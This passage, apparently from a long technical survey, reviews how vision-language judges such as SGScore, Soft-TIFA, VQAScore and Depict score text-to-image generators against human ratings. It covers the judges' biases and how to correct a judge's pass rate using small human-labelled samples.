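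SGScore = α × object recall + (1 − α) × relation recall

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.5. In the example of the dog, the sofa and the lamp, the image has no lamp and shows the dog in front of the sofa. Object recall is therefore 2/3 and relation recall is 0/2, so SGScore is 0.33.

They considered using a scene-graph generator to extract a graph from each picture, but chose a general model because it can handle many kinds of picture and a much larger vocabulary. Their zero-shot tests of OvSGTR had shown them the limits of such a generator. Multiple choice is also easier than extraction because the right predicate is among the options, and random guessing among four options would still score 25% on average.

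The questions can be ambiguous when a scene contains several objects of one class. MegaSG numbers them, as in "person.2" and "person.3", but a question about "the person" could refer to either. If the judge asks "Is there a person in the image?" once for each of them, the correct answer is "yes" both times even if the image shows only one person.

#### Object and relation recall for two generators

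Chen and colleagues tested SD v1.5 and SDXL on 5,000 graphs from MegaSG. In the basic setting, the prompt was a list of triplets, such as "cat sitting on desk, dog near chair". They then had a language model rewrite each graph as a scene description, and finally added the feedback loop described below. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Generator and setting | Object recall | Relation recall | SGScore |
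|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 54.6 |
| SD v1.5, rewritten prompts | 75.5 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| SD v1.5, rewritten prompts and feedback | 79.9 | 54.0 | 67.0 |
| SDXL | 77.2 | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| SDXL, rewritten prompts | 88.1 | 60.4 | 74.2 |
| SDXL, rewritten prompts and feedback | 91.3 | 63.2 | 77.3 |

Relation recall is lower than object recall in every row, partly because some objects are missing. If SD v1.5 draws each object 64.9% of the time, independently of the others, it draws both objects of a pair only 42% of the time. That is close to its relation recall of 44.2%, so missing objects could account for most of its failed relations. The same calculation for SDXL with feedback gives 83%, well above its relation recall of 63.2%, so either SDXL often draws both objects but gets the relation wrong, or Gemini often fails to recognize the relation.

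#### From 64.9 to 44.7 as scenes get harder

Chen and colleagues sorted a larger set of 50,000 scene graphs into simple (one to three relations), medium (four to seven) and hard (eight or more). SD v1.5's SGScore fell from 64.9 on simple scenes to 44.7 on hard ones, and SDXL's fell from 72.9 to 59.6. The drop is plausible because a generator has more to get right in a crowded scene, but Gemini may also make more mistakes on crowded pictures, and these scores can't separate the two causes.

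On the human-made graphs of Visual Genome, by contrast, SD v1.5 scored higher on hard scenes than on simple ones (53.9 against 51.9), and so did SDXL (69.6 against 59.6). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of hard scenes, only 173. Chance alone is unlikely to explain SDXL's ten-point rise, though, because the standard error of an average over 173 scenes can't exceed four points. The kinds of relation probably matter too, since a large Visual Genome graph may consist mostly of easy facts, such as a man wearing a shirt or a house having windows.

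### Redrawing what was missing

Chen and colleagues also use Gemini's answers to correct pictures. If Gemini reports missing objects or relations, the program collects them in a "missing graph" and generates a second picture from that graph alone. For the example, this might be a picture of a lamp to the left of a sofa. An add-on called IP-Adapter then guides the generator with the prompt and both pictures:

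Z = A(prompt) + 0.5 × A(first picture) + 0.5 × A(second picture)

Here A is the output of the generator's attention step, which controls how much each part of the new picture draws on each part of the input. Z guides the final picture. Chen and colleagues run this correction once.

The feedback raised SGScore by 4.8 points for SD v1.5 and 3.0 for SDXL. Rewriting the prompts had already added 7.6 and 8.7 points, so most of the total improvement came from the rewriting.

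The judge that finds the faults also scores the corrected pictures, which could raise the score even if the pictures don't improve. Suppose every picture is correct, but the judge wrongly reports a fault in 10% of them. The program redraws those pictures, and the judge makes the same kind of mistake on 10% of the new ones. Only 1% of all the pictures now fail, so the pass rate has risen from 90% to 99%.

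One of their experiments suggests that this effect was small. They ran IP-Adapter for SD v1.5 with only the first picture as a guide, leaving out the picture of the missing parts, and SGScore fell from 62.1 to 60.4. If a second attempt alone could raise the score, it should have risen here too, although IP-Adapter may have damaged the pictures enough to hide the effect.

A false alarm can also make a picture worse without lowering its score. If Gemini fails to detect a lamp, the loop may add a second one, and the extra lamp doesn't lower recall.

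### When the same model writes the graphs and judges the pictures

MegaSG contains a million photographs from COCO, Objects365 and Open Images, whose objects were already labelled. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the relations between the objects, given each photograph and its objects' names and bounding boxes. The same model later judged the generated images, so its biases could affect both the reference graphs and the scores. If it tends to write "near" where a person would write "sitting at", it may also choose "near" when it answers the multiple-choice question. Object recall is less affected because the object names came from the older datasets.

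Chen and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o, Qwen-VL-Max and LLaVA 1.5 on pictures that SD v1.5 had generated from Visual Genome graphs, and found only minimal differences in the scores. People wrote those graphs, so Gemini had no part in them. But two judges can give the same average score while disagreeing about many individual pictures, and if all four models answer "yes" too often, their scores will agree and all be too high. The test also covered only one generator, so it couldn't show whether the judges rank generators in the same order.

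Chen and colleagues also ran SGScore on the TIFA benchmark's 4,081 prompts and found that SGScore and the TIFA score showed the same trend across versions of Stable Diffusion. This is stronger evidence that SGScore can rank generators, because TIFA used different questions and a different model to answer them. The evidence would be stronger still if the comparison used generators of similar quality from several developers. Chen and colleagues left DSG out because of its computing cost, which they estimate at about $7 for 5,000 images, compared with $1.50 for SGScore.

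For each of 1,000 photographs, three annotators saw the original and four generated pictures, from SD v1.5, SD v2.1, SDXL, and SDXL with rewriting and feedback. They chose the picture that best preserved the photograph's objects and relations, so the study doesn't test the individual answers. Both the annotators and SGScore favoured SDXL with rewriting and feedback. But the annotators compared the pictures with a photograph, which shows much that a graph leaves out, and those details could have influenced their choices. The study also had no version with rewriting alone, so we can't tell whether people noticed the effect of the feedback.

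#### Extra objects and colours

Because SGScore measures only recall, an unrequested cushion doesn't affect it. Penalizing such extras automatically may be hard. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to identify harmful extras, such as unwanted chairs and cutlery around a requested table, but their human raters couldn't agree on which extras were faults. Their judge builds a graph from the picture, and a language model then answers questions using only that graph, so anything the extractor misses is lost. On 12,000 pictures, the judge's Spearman correlation with human scores was only 0.27, compared with 0.13 for CLIPScore.

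MegaSG has no attributes, so SGScore doesn't check colours or materials. Chen and colleagues defend this with a test in which SD v1.5's recall was 93.9% for single objects and 90.1% for single objects with an attribute, such as "red apple". But testing whether a model swaps attributes between objects requires prompts with at least two objects, such as their own example of a red apple above a black car.

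### GenEval 2: from three to ten atoms

Kamath and colleagues built GenEval 2 after finding that the original GenEval had become too easy and its detector too unreliable. It has 800 prompts made from templates, and it measures a prompt's difficulty by its number of atoms. An atom is an object, attribute, count or relation, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The benchmark has 100 prompts for each number of atoms from three to ten.

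The vocabulary has 40 objects, half of them from COCO, and 18 colours, patterns and materials. Counts go from two to seven. Six of the nine relations are spatial, including "in front of" and "behind", and the other three are "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over".

People marked each atom as right or wrong on pictures from the same eight generators as in the audit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 84.4% of atoms right, but only 31.0% of its pictures had every atom right. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image did best, with every atom right in 35.8% of its pictures. Gemini drew 99.0% of objects correctly, but got only 70.1% of counts and 70.2% of positions right.

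#### VQAScore and Soft-TIFA

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) introduced VQAScore, which puts the whole prompt into one question: "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", so it reflects the model's confidence, but it is a single number for the whole prompt.

Soft-TIFA uses the same kind of probability for each atom. The prompts come from templates, so the questions can too, and every atom gets exactly one. Take "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which has seven atoms. The questions include "How many bicycles are in the image?" and "Are the bicycles in front of the cows?", and the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives each expected answer a probability p. There are two ways to average the N probabilities:

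AM = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

GM = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to estimate whether the whole picture is right, because multiplying by one very small probability lowers the score. When Flux.1-dev drew this prompt with the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows, Qwen3-VL gave the two counts probabilities of less than one in ten million and the other five atoms 0.99 each. The AM was 0.71 and the GM was 0.01.

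A picture with one clear mistake can still get a high GM, especially if the prompt is long. Suppose one atom has a probability of 0.01 and all the others have 0.99. The GM is 0.21 for a prompt with three atoms, 0.51 for seven and 0.63 for ten, although people would fail all three pictures. This probably helps explain why the GM scores are higher than the human ones. Gemini's average GM is 44.6, while people passed 31.0% of its pictures. Qwen-Image's average is 33.8, while people passed 26.8%. The GM is therefore better for comparing generators than for estimating how many of their pictures are right.

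#### 94.5% against 92.4% and 91.6%

Kamath and colleagues compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gets 50%. With Qwen3-VL as the model behind each method, the GM version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, the AM version 93.0%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%.

These figures are inflated because short prompts are much easier to draw correctly than long ones. Based on the human pass rates for each prompt length, a method could reach about 79% without looking at the images, just by giving shorter prompts higher scores. Relative to that baseline, all the methods add less than their AUROC suggests, though their ranking still holds.

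Soft-TIFA's lead also depends on the prompts and the model. On pictures from the original prompts, the GM version scored 94.2% and VQAScore 93.5%. On pictures from rewritten prompts, the gap was wider, with scores of 94.4% and 90.5%. With GPT-4o in place of Qwen3-VL, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 91.2% against 90.6%. Most of the human labels came from one annotator, but in a pilot study of 200 items, three annotators all agreed on 91%.

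#### Why small questions might drift less

Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to suffer less from benchmark drift than VQAScore. They ran both methods with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. VQAScore's AUROC was high for generators older than the Qwen version but fell for newer ones, while Soft-TIFA's fell much less. Over all the pictures, using the oldest Qwen version instead of the newest lowered VQAScore's AUROC from 92.4% to 87.0%, but lowered Soft-TIFA's only from 94.5% to 93.0%.

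A possible reason, Kamath and colleagues suggest, is that a question such as "What color are the bicycles?" stays easy even when the picture's style is unfamiliar, while a question about seven atoms at once gives the model more chances to go wrong. They warn that Soft-TIFA could also drift over a longer period. All eight generators came out before the version of Qwen they recommend, so the results can't show how well that version judges images from later generators.

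### GenEval 2 scores in 2026

Researchers now use GenEval 2 to measure improvements from training. *UniEvo-VL* reports that GM rose from 32.97 to 35.53 when GPT-5.6-Luna supplied the criticism during training, but fell slightly from 32.86 to 32.37 when a Qwen model did.

Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* estimates that with one picture per prompt, the GM's standard deviation between runs is about 1.3 points for SD 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. The difference between two such runs would then have a standard deviation of 1.8 to 3.4 points. A gain of 2.56 is within that range, although *UniEvo-VL* used another generator, which may vary less. Generating four pictures per prompt halves the standard deviation.

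The model that answers the questions can make a much larger difference. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* put the same questions to Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B and averaged the answers in the same way, but Qwen-Image-2512 scored much higher with InternVL. A GenEval 2 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which model answered the questions.

### Prompts that ask for something to be absent

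DSG and Soft-TIFA mostly treat "yes" as the right answer, which fails when a prompt excludes something. For "a street with no cars", a judge might ask "Are there any cars?" and mark the correct answer, "no", as a fault. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested this on photographs with four possible captions each, many containing negations. With Qwen3.5-27B, Soft-TIFA's scoring rule picked the right caption only 19.1% of the time, worse than guessing. DSG reached 34.7% and VQAScore 84.7%. VQAScore does well because its single question includes the negation.

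Their own judge, Depict, has the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the caption alone. If v and t are the probabilities of "yes" from the picture and the caption, and v′ and t′ those of "no", the score for the question is

a = v × t + v′ × t′

Suppose the picture correctly shows an empty street, and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 from the picture and 0.95 from the caption, with the remaining probability on "yes". Soft-TIFA's rule would score this picture 0.1. The new rule gives 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. With this rule alone, accuracy on the caption test rose to 88.3%. The complete version of Depict, which also averages in a score for the whole caption, reached 86.9%.

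This problem doesn't affect GenEval 2, which has no negated prompts, but it limits the use of Soft-TIFA's rule on prompts that people write themselves. Depict has a different weakness, because the same model answers from both the caption and the picture. If that model tends to report cars on every street, it may do so in both answers, and the shared mistake would count as agreement.

### How often judges say "yes" too readily

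In 2023, Cho and colleagues found that PaLI had a strong bias towards answering "yes". The three generators' average DSG score was 62.8% with people's answers and 82.6% with PaLI's, and the two sets of answers agreed 73.8% of the time. Treating the scores as shares of the same questions, which is only approximate, implies that PaLI answered "yes" and people "no" on about 23% of the questions, while the reverse happened on only 3%. PaLI therefore answered "yes" to roughly 60% of the questions that people answered "no" to. The bias was extreme for written text, where PaLI almost always answered "yes" if the picture contained any text.

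Newer models do better, but the bias toward "yes" hasn't disappeared. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) compares several judges with human answers to 1,810 yes-or-no questions about 100 pictures by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The weaker judges answered "yes" more often than people did. Asking all the questions about a picture at once, rather than one at a time, barely changed the answers.

In *IGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of generated infographics, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from human answers on 12.12% of the questions about how a chart represents its data, mostly because Gemini missed a fault. They differed on only 2.5% of the questions about titles and subtitles. The bias therefore seems to be strongest where a fault is hard to see.

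The GenEval 2 results suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B gives, very roughly, an average of 0.96 points for each correct atom and 0.13 for each wrong one. These two values reproduce its AM scores for all eight generators to within two points. For SD 2.1, where people found 33.7% of the atoms correct, they give 0.96 × 33.7 + 0.13 × 66.3 = 41.0, and the actual score was 40.8. For Gemini they give 83.1, and the actual score was 82.8. A wrong atom therefore earned much less credit from Qwen3-VL than a wrong item did from PaLI. Some of the improvement must come from the form of the questions, because a question like "How many bicycles are in the image?" can't be answered with "yes".

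Even a small bias makes generators look more alike. Gemini's share of correct atoms is 50.7 points higher than SD 2.1's in human judgments, but only 42.0 points higher in Soft-TIFA's, mainly because Soft-TIFA gives SD 2.1 credit for many atoms it drew wrongly.

The average also hides a large error in the other direction. On the three action relations, "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over", people gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini an average score of 65.0, while Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4. Soft-TIFA rejects many pictures of these relations that people accept, so a developer who relied on it would greatly underestimate how well the generators draw actions.

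## Rival judges tested on the same images

The agreement figures for GenEval, PSG-Score and Soft-TIFA come from different images, prompts and rating instructions, so they can't show which judge is best. Since 2024, several studies have run rival judges on the same images. No judge wins in all of them, because the ranking depends on the kind of fault, the model behind each judge and the question people answered about the images.

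### Twelve metrics and eight kinds of prompt

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) compared twelve metrics, none of them their own, on 2,400 images. The prompts, images and human scores come from T2I-CompBench++. Two early versions of Stable Diffusion and four methods from the same period generated the images.

Five of the metrics are embedding-based. CLIPScore and a similar score from the model BLIP-2 compare the picture with the prompt, while PickScore, HPS and ImageReward are also trained on human preferences. Another five use questions about the picture: TIFA, DSG, VQAScore, B-VQA and DA Score. CLIP-IQA and Aesthetic Score rate how a picture looks without using the prompt.

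The table gives each family's average Spearman correlation with the human scores, calculated from the results for single metrics.

| Category | Best family | Second family | Worst family | Best single metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Questions, 0.67 | Embeddings, 0.32 | Image-only, 0.07 | DA Score, 0.77 |
| Shape | Questions, 0.40 | Embeddings, 0.36 | Image-only, 0.14 | ImageReward, 0.52 |
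| Texture | Questions, 0.63 | Embeddings, 0.59 | Image-only, 0.04 | ImageReward, 0.73 |
| Counting | Questions, 0.47 | Embeddings, 0.38 | Image-only, 0.05 | TIFA, 0.53 |
| 2D spatial relations | Embeddings, 0.37 | Questions, 0.35 | Image-only, 0.11 | VQAScore, 0.53 |
| 3D spatial relations | Embeddings, 0.34 | Questions, 0.32 | Image-only, 0.11 | DSG, 0.43 |
| Other relations | Embeddings, 0.45 | Questions, 0.43 | Image-only, 0.07 | HPS, 0.54 |
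| Complex prompts | Questions, 0.49 | Embeddings, 0.27 | Image-only, 0.04 | VQAScore, 0.64 |

Question-based metrics clearly lead on colour, counting and complex prompts. In the other five categories, the two main families score within 0.05 of each other, and metrics within a family differ by much more. On 2D relations, for example, VQAScore reaches 0.53 and B-VQA only 0.26, although both are question-based.

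No metric ranks first in all eight categories, partly because each was built to check particular things. DA Score uses questions about objects and their attributes, which helps with colour but not with position. TIFA ranks first on counting but ninth on 3D relations. VQAScore is the most consistent, with the highest average (0.53) and no rank below fifth.

Kasaei and colleagues found that the question-based metrics often give scores close to 1, so they can't separate the better pictures from each other. CLIPScore instead gives most pictures similar middling scores.

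Some of the leads may be due to chance. If the images are evenly divided among the categories, each has about 300, so a correlation near 0.4 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. DSG's lead over HPS on 3D relations is only 0.01.

The study has no category for whether an object is present. It also has no detector-based judge, although T2I-CompBench++ uses a detector to check positions.

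### Ordering pictures by their number of errors

In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) tested metrics against error counts instead of ratings. Their test, T2IScoreScore, arranges pictures for one prompt in a graph. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group of pictures shows all of this, the next lacks the fruit, and a third lacks the fruit and has a blue shirt. A good metric should give lower scores at each step. The test never compares pictures that only lack the fruit with pictures that only have the wrong shirt, because people could reasonably disagree about which error is worse.

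The 165 graphs have 4 to 76 pictures each, and three people checked every graph. The ordering score is the Spearman correlation between the number of errors and the metric's score along each path, with the sign reversed so that 100 is perfect.

With GPT-4V answering their questions, the question-based judges TIFA and DSG did only slightly better than CLIPScore, which needs about a millionth of the computing power. CLIPScore scored 71.4, TIFA 77.9 and DSG 79.6. On errors that generators had made by themselves, CLIPScore scored 69.3, TIFA 69.5 and DSG 73.0. DSG fell to 29.5 when a weak model, Fuyu, answered the questions.

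Saxon and colleagues point out that the ordering score is slightly unfair to CLIPScore. If four pictures have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors, a judge that scores them 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets a perfect correlation, but one that scores them 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 gets about 0.95. Metrics based on a few questions produce exact ties much more often than CLIPScore does.

A second measure has the opposite bias. It checks how well a metric separates neighbouring groups of pictures, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

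D = max |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

D is the largest difference, across all scores s, between the shares of pictures in the two groups that score s or less. CLIPScore reached 90.7% on this measure, and no question-based judge exceeded 85.0%. But if each group has only one picture, D is 1 whenever the two scores differ, even if the worse picture scores higher. Many groups in the test are small, so CLIPScore's lead over the question-based judges is weak evidence that it detects errors better than they do.

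These results describe the models of 2024. The gap between CLIPScore and the question-based judges is much wider in comparisons from 2026.

### GenEval's detector against DynEval and other judges

*DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) included GenEval's detector-based judge in a comparison with human ratings. The paper's own judge, DynEval-4B, is a small vision-language model trained on the answers of a much larger one. It writes questions about the prompt and builds a scene graph of the image to ask whether each object is well formed.

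On GenEval's own images, the detector-based judge had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, slightly below VQAScore's. The detector was at a disadvantage because it gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Even if human ratings were spread evenly and the detector split them perfectly at the median, its correlation would be only 0.87. The detector could not run on the other six image sets because they lack the records of required objects that it needs.

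The table shows the Spearman correlations of four other judges.

| Test set | CLIPScore | VQAScore | GenEval 2's judge | DynEval-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EvalMuse | 0.30 | 0.49 | – | 0.79 |
| GenAI-Bench | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| TIFA160 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| RichHF-18K | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| EvalMi-50K | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
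| T2I-Eval-Bench | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

DynEval-4B leads on five of the seven sets, and GenEval 2's judge leads on the other two. DynEval-4B's correlation with human ratings varies widely between test sets; it is 0.80 on TIFA160 and 0.49 on T2I-Eval-Bench. Marjit and colleagues also report correlations on four more sets, but those sets have no human ratings, so the correlations don't measure agreement with people.

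### The same model behind every judge

The VQAScore results in that table come from the model it used in 2024, while DynEval-4B is built on the newer Qwen3-VL-4B, so the comparison mixes the quality of the method with the quality of the model. When Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore on Qwen3-VL-4B, its correlation rose to 0.63 on GenAI-Bench and 0.61 on RichHF-18K, both higher than DynEval-4B's. On TIFA160 it fell to 0.66, and DynEval-4B remained ahead.

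They then ran four judges on a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, with these Spearman correlations:

| Judge | GenAI-Bench (9,600 pictures) | TIFA160 (800) | RichHF-18K (955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Soft-TIFA's scoring rule | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Depict | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Depict, the paper's own judge, has the highest correlation on all three sets, but only its lead on GenAI-Bench is clearly larger than chance would explain. It takes about five times as long as VQAScore, 0.49 seconds per image against 0.10.

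Differences in the prompts explain much of why VQAScore has a large lead over Soft-TIFA's rule on GenAI-Bench but trails Soft-TIFA on GenEval 2. On GenAI-Bench prompts that need only basic skills, such as attributes and spatial relations, VQAScore's correlation is 0.69, just ahead of 0.66 for Soft-TIFA's rule. On prompts that need counting, comparison, negation or similar skills, VQAScore leads by 0.61 to 0.36. Soft-TIFA's rule does worst on negation, which GenEval 2 doesn't test, with a correlation of only 0.06.

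Marjit and colleagues and Ramos and colleagues each found their own judge best overall. Saxon and colleagues had warned about such tests in 2024, because authors may unintentionally choose pictures that suit their method. The results for VQAScore show that the choice of model for a rival judge can matter just as much. (Saxon and colleagues mostly tested other people's metrics, but they did add ALIGNScore, a variant of CLIPScore they had made themselves.)

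### Gecko: four ways to ask people

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on the task people are given. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected more than 100,000 human annotations of pictures from four generators. People did one of four tasks: rating how well a picture fitted its prompt from 1 to 5, marking which words of the prompt the picture got right, answering yes-or-no questions about the picture, or choosing the better of two pictures.

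The table shows results on 1,000 prompts from existing datasets. The first three columns are Spearman correlations, and the last is the percentage of pairs in which the judge made the same choice as people.

| Judge | Marking words | Rating 1–5 | Yes-or-no questions | Choosing from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidCLIP | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 64.3 |
| TIFA | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 41.7 |
| DSG | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 49.6 |
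| VQAScore | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 73.1 |
| Gecko | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 72.2 |

DSG is well ahead of PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIPScore, when people assess one picture at a time, but PyramidCLIP is almost 15 points ahead when they choose between two. Ties probably explain much of this. A judge that asks five questions and counts the correct answers can give only six different scores, so two pictures often tie. Gecko, which Wiles and colleagues built, uses the model's confidence in each answer and so has fewer ties. VQAScore still ranks first on pairs, less than a point ahead of Gecko. On a second set of 1,000 prompts, written to test particular skills, Gecko leads on all four tasks.

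The task people are given can also change which generator appears better. Google's Imagen did significantly worse than Muse, another Google generator, on the prompts from existing datasets when people marked words, but significantly better when they chose between two pictures.

People's ratings of single pictures also predicted their choices between pairs only about 70% of the time, even on prompts that Wiles and colleagues selected because annotators tended to agree on them. A judge that perfectly reproduced the ratings would therefore still disagree with the pairwise choices fairly often.

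### 168 disagreements with Gemini

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined single verdicts more closely in *UniGenBench++*. Their benchmark splits each prompt into separate requirements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro decides whether the picture meets each one. To test it, they had five people label 1,200 requirements on pictures from ten generators, without seeing Gemini's answers or the generators' names.

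Gemini agreed with the majority on 86.0% of the requirements. Single annotators agreed with the majority of the other four on 94.8%. The 168 disagreements had these main causes:

| Cause | Gemini wrongly passed | Gemini wrongly failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions or a logical combination | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Ambiguous position, relation or action | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Borderline visual evidence | 16 | 20 | 36 |
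| Written text | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Total | 73 | 95 | 168 |

People would hesitate over many of these cases too. Gemini did worst on logical reasoning, with 80% agreement, and the five annotators also agreed least with each other there.

Wang and colleagues call Gemini moderately conservative because it wrongly failed more requirements than it wrongly passed. But it had far more chances to wrongly fail one, since people judged that the images met about 992 of the 1,200 requirements and missed about 208. Gemini failed about 10% of the requirements that were met and passed 35% of those that were not.

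The 86.0% is also only 3.3 points above the 82.7% agreement with people that a judge would reach by passing every requirement. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older open model, agreed with people on 76%, which is worse than passing everything. GPT-5.6 agreed on 87%, only slightly more than Gemini.

### Accuracy, correlation and ranking agreement

All three models ranked the ten generators in nearly the same order as people did. The Spearman correlation between the human ranking and the model's was 0.96 for Gemini and GPT-5.6, and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Gemini and people agreed on the top three, and their largest difference was on FLUX.2-dev, which people ranked fourth and Gemini ranked sixth.

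A judge can rank generators well despite many wrong verdicts because the ranking uses only averages. Let p be the share of requirements that a generator really meets, m the share of correct ones that the judge fails, and f the share of wrong ones that it passes. The judge's score for the generator is then

(1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f) × p

If m and f are the same for every generator and add up to less than 1, a higher p always gives a higher score. For example, a judge with m = 0.2 and f = 0.4 gives a score of 76% to a generator that meets 90% of requirements and 72% to one that meets 80%. The judge ranks the two correctly, although it gets more than a fifth of the verdicts wrong for each and shrinks the difference between them from ten points to four.

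The ranking of generators can change if the judge scores some more harshly than others, as GenEval's detector did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Error rates probably differed between generators in *UniGenBench++* too, because similar rates would have narrowed the range of scores, yet the scores Gemini gave ranged almost as widely as those people gave (60.0 to 92.5, against 60.8 to 94.2). In that case, the differences barely changed the ranking.

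A high ranking correlation is also easier to reach when the generators differ widely, as these ten did, and when people and the judge rate the same images. When Wang and colleagues ranked the generators from random samples of 800 human-labelled requirements, the average correlation with the full human ranking was about 0.93. Using Gemini instead of people therefore changed the ranking less than leaving out a third of the requirements did.

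Correlation over single pictures measures whether better pictures tend to get higher scores, but not whether the scores are at the right level. If a judge gives every correct picture 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, its scores correlate perfectly with the human verdicts, but a cut-off of 0.5 would pass every wrong picture. The correlation can also rise just because the test mixes easy and hard prompts, as the mix of prompt lengths in GenEval 2 raised AUROC.

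A developer checking whether a particular picture is missing its lamp therefore needs the judge's error rates on correct and wrong pictures. Someone comparing two generators needs to know whether those rates are the same for both, which a correlation of 0.96 across ten very different generators can't establish.

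## Correcting a detector's count with a small human sample

If we know how often a judge errs on a generator's pictures, we can use the judge's pass rate to estimate the generator's true success rate. The error rates have to come from human labels, but a hundred labelled pictures per generator can be enough for a useful correction. Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, tried this with pictures of animals.

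The prompts asked for one to six animals, chosen from ten kinds, in varied places, light and weather. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stable Cascade and FLUX.1-dev each generated 10,000 images. The detectors YOLOv8 and DETR and the vision-language model LLaVA then checked the number of animals in every image. Two researchers independently labelled 100 images per generator and settled their disagreements by discussion. They didn't count an animal if most of its body was outside the frame, a rule the detectors don't apply.

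### From the true rate to the reported rate

The earlier formula for a judge's score also works for whole pictures. Let p be the share of a generator's pictures that are correct, tpr (the true positive rate) the share of correct pictures that the judge passes, and fpr (the false positive rate) the share of wrong ones that it passes. Then

reported rate = tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are correct, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. It passes 270 of the correct pictures and 70 of the 700 wrong ones, so it reports 34% although the true rate is 30%. Checking a million pictures would still give 34%. Researchers call reporting the raw pass rate in this way "classify and count". Its main danger is that a large number of pictures makes a biased figure look precise.

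Whether the reported rate is too high or too low depends on the generator's true rate, p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it is too high when p is below fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr) and too low when p is above it. With the rates in the example, the turning point is 50%. A judge with a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.3 overestimates every generator below 75% and underestimates every generator above it. This is one way a gap like GenEval's can open as generators improve. High overall accuracy doesn't prevent this bias. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) found considerable errors when accurate classifiers counted attributes such as youth in generated pictures, and the size of the error depended on the classifier's accuracy for each class.

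Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (reported rate − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

In the example, the formula gives (0.34 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

### Why the correction fails when tpr and fpr are close

The formula divides by tpr − fpr, so when that difference is small, errors in the measured rates are magnified. If the labelled sample puts fpr 0.05 too high, the corrected rate in the example becomes (0.34 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 25% instead of 30%. A worse judge, with a tpr of 0.5 and an fpr of 0.3, would report 36% for the same generator, and the same error in fpr would give (0.36 − 0.35) / 0.15 = 7%. If tpr and fpr are equal, the judge reports the same rate whatever p is, and no formula can recover p from it.

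Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With r as the reported rate, n as the number of machine verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ as the numbers of correct and wrong pictures that people labelled, it is

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × fpr(1 − fpr)/m₀ + p² × tpr(1 − tpr)/m₁ ] / (tpr − fpr)²

Adding machine verdicts reduces only the first term. With 10,000 verdicts, that term is already tiny, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample.

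### The animal counts

The table shows how many pictures people and the judges accepted.

| Generator | People, of 100 | YOLOv8, of 10,000 | DETR, of 10,000 | LLaVA, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61 | 6,075 | 6,271 | 5,669 |
| Stable Cascade | 5 | 1,006 | 918 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 65 | 5,878 | 6,330 | 6,072 |

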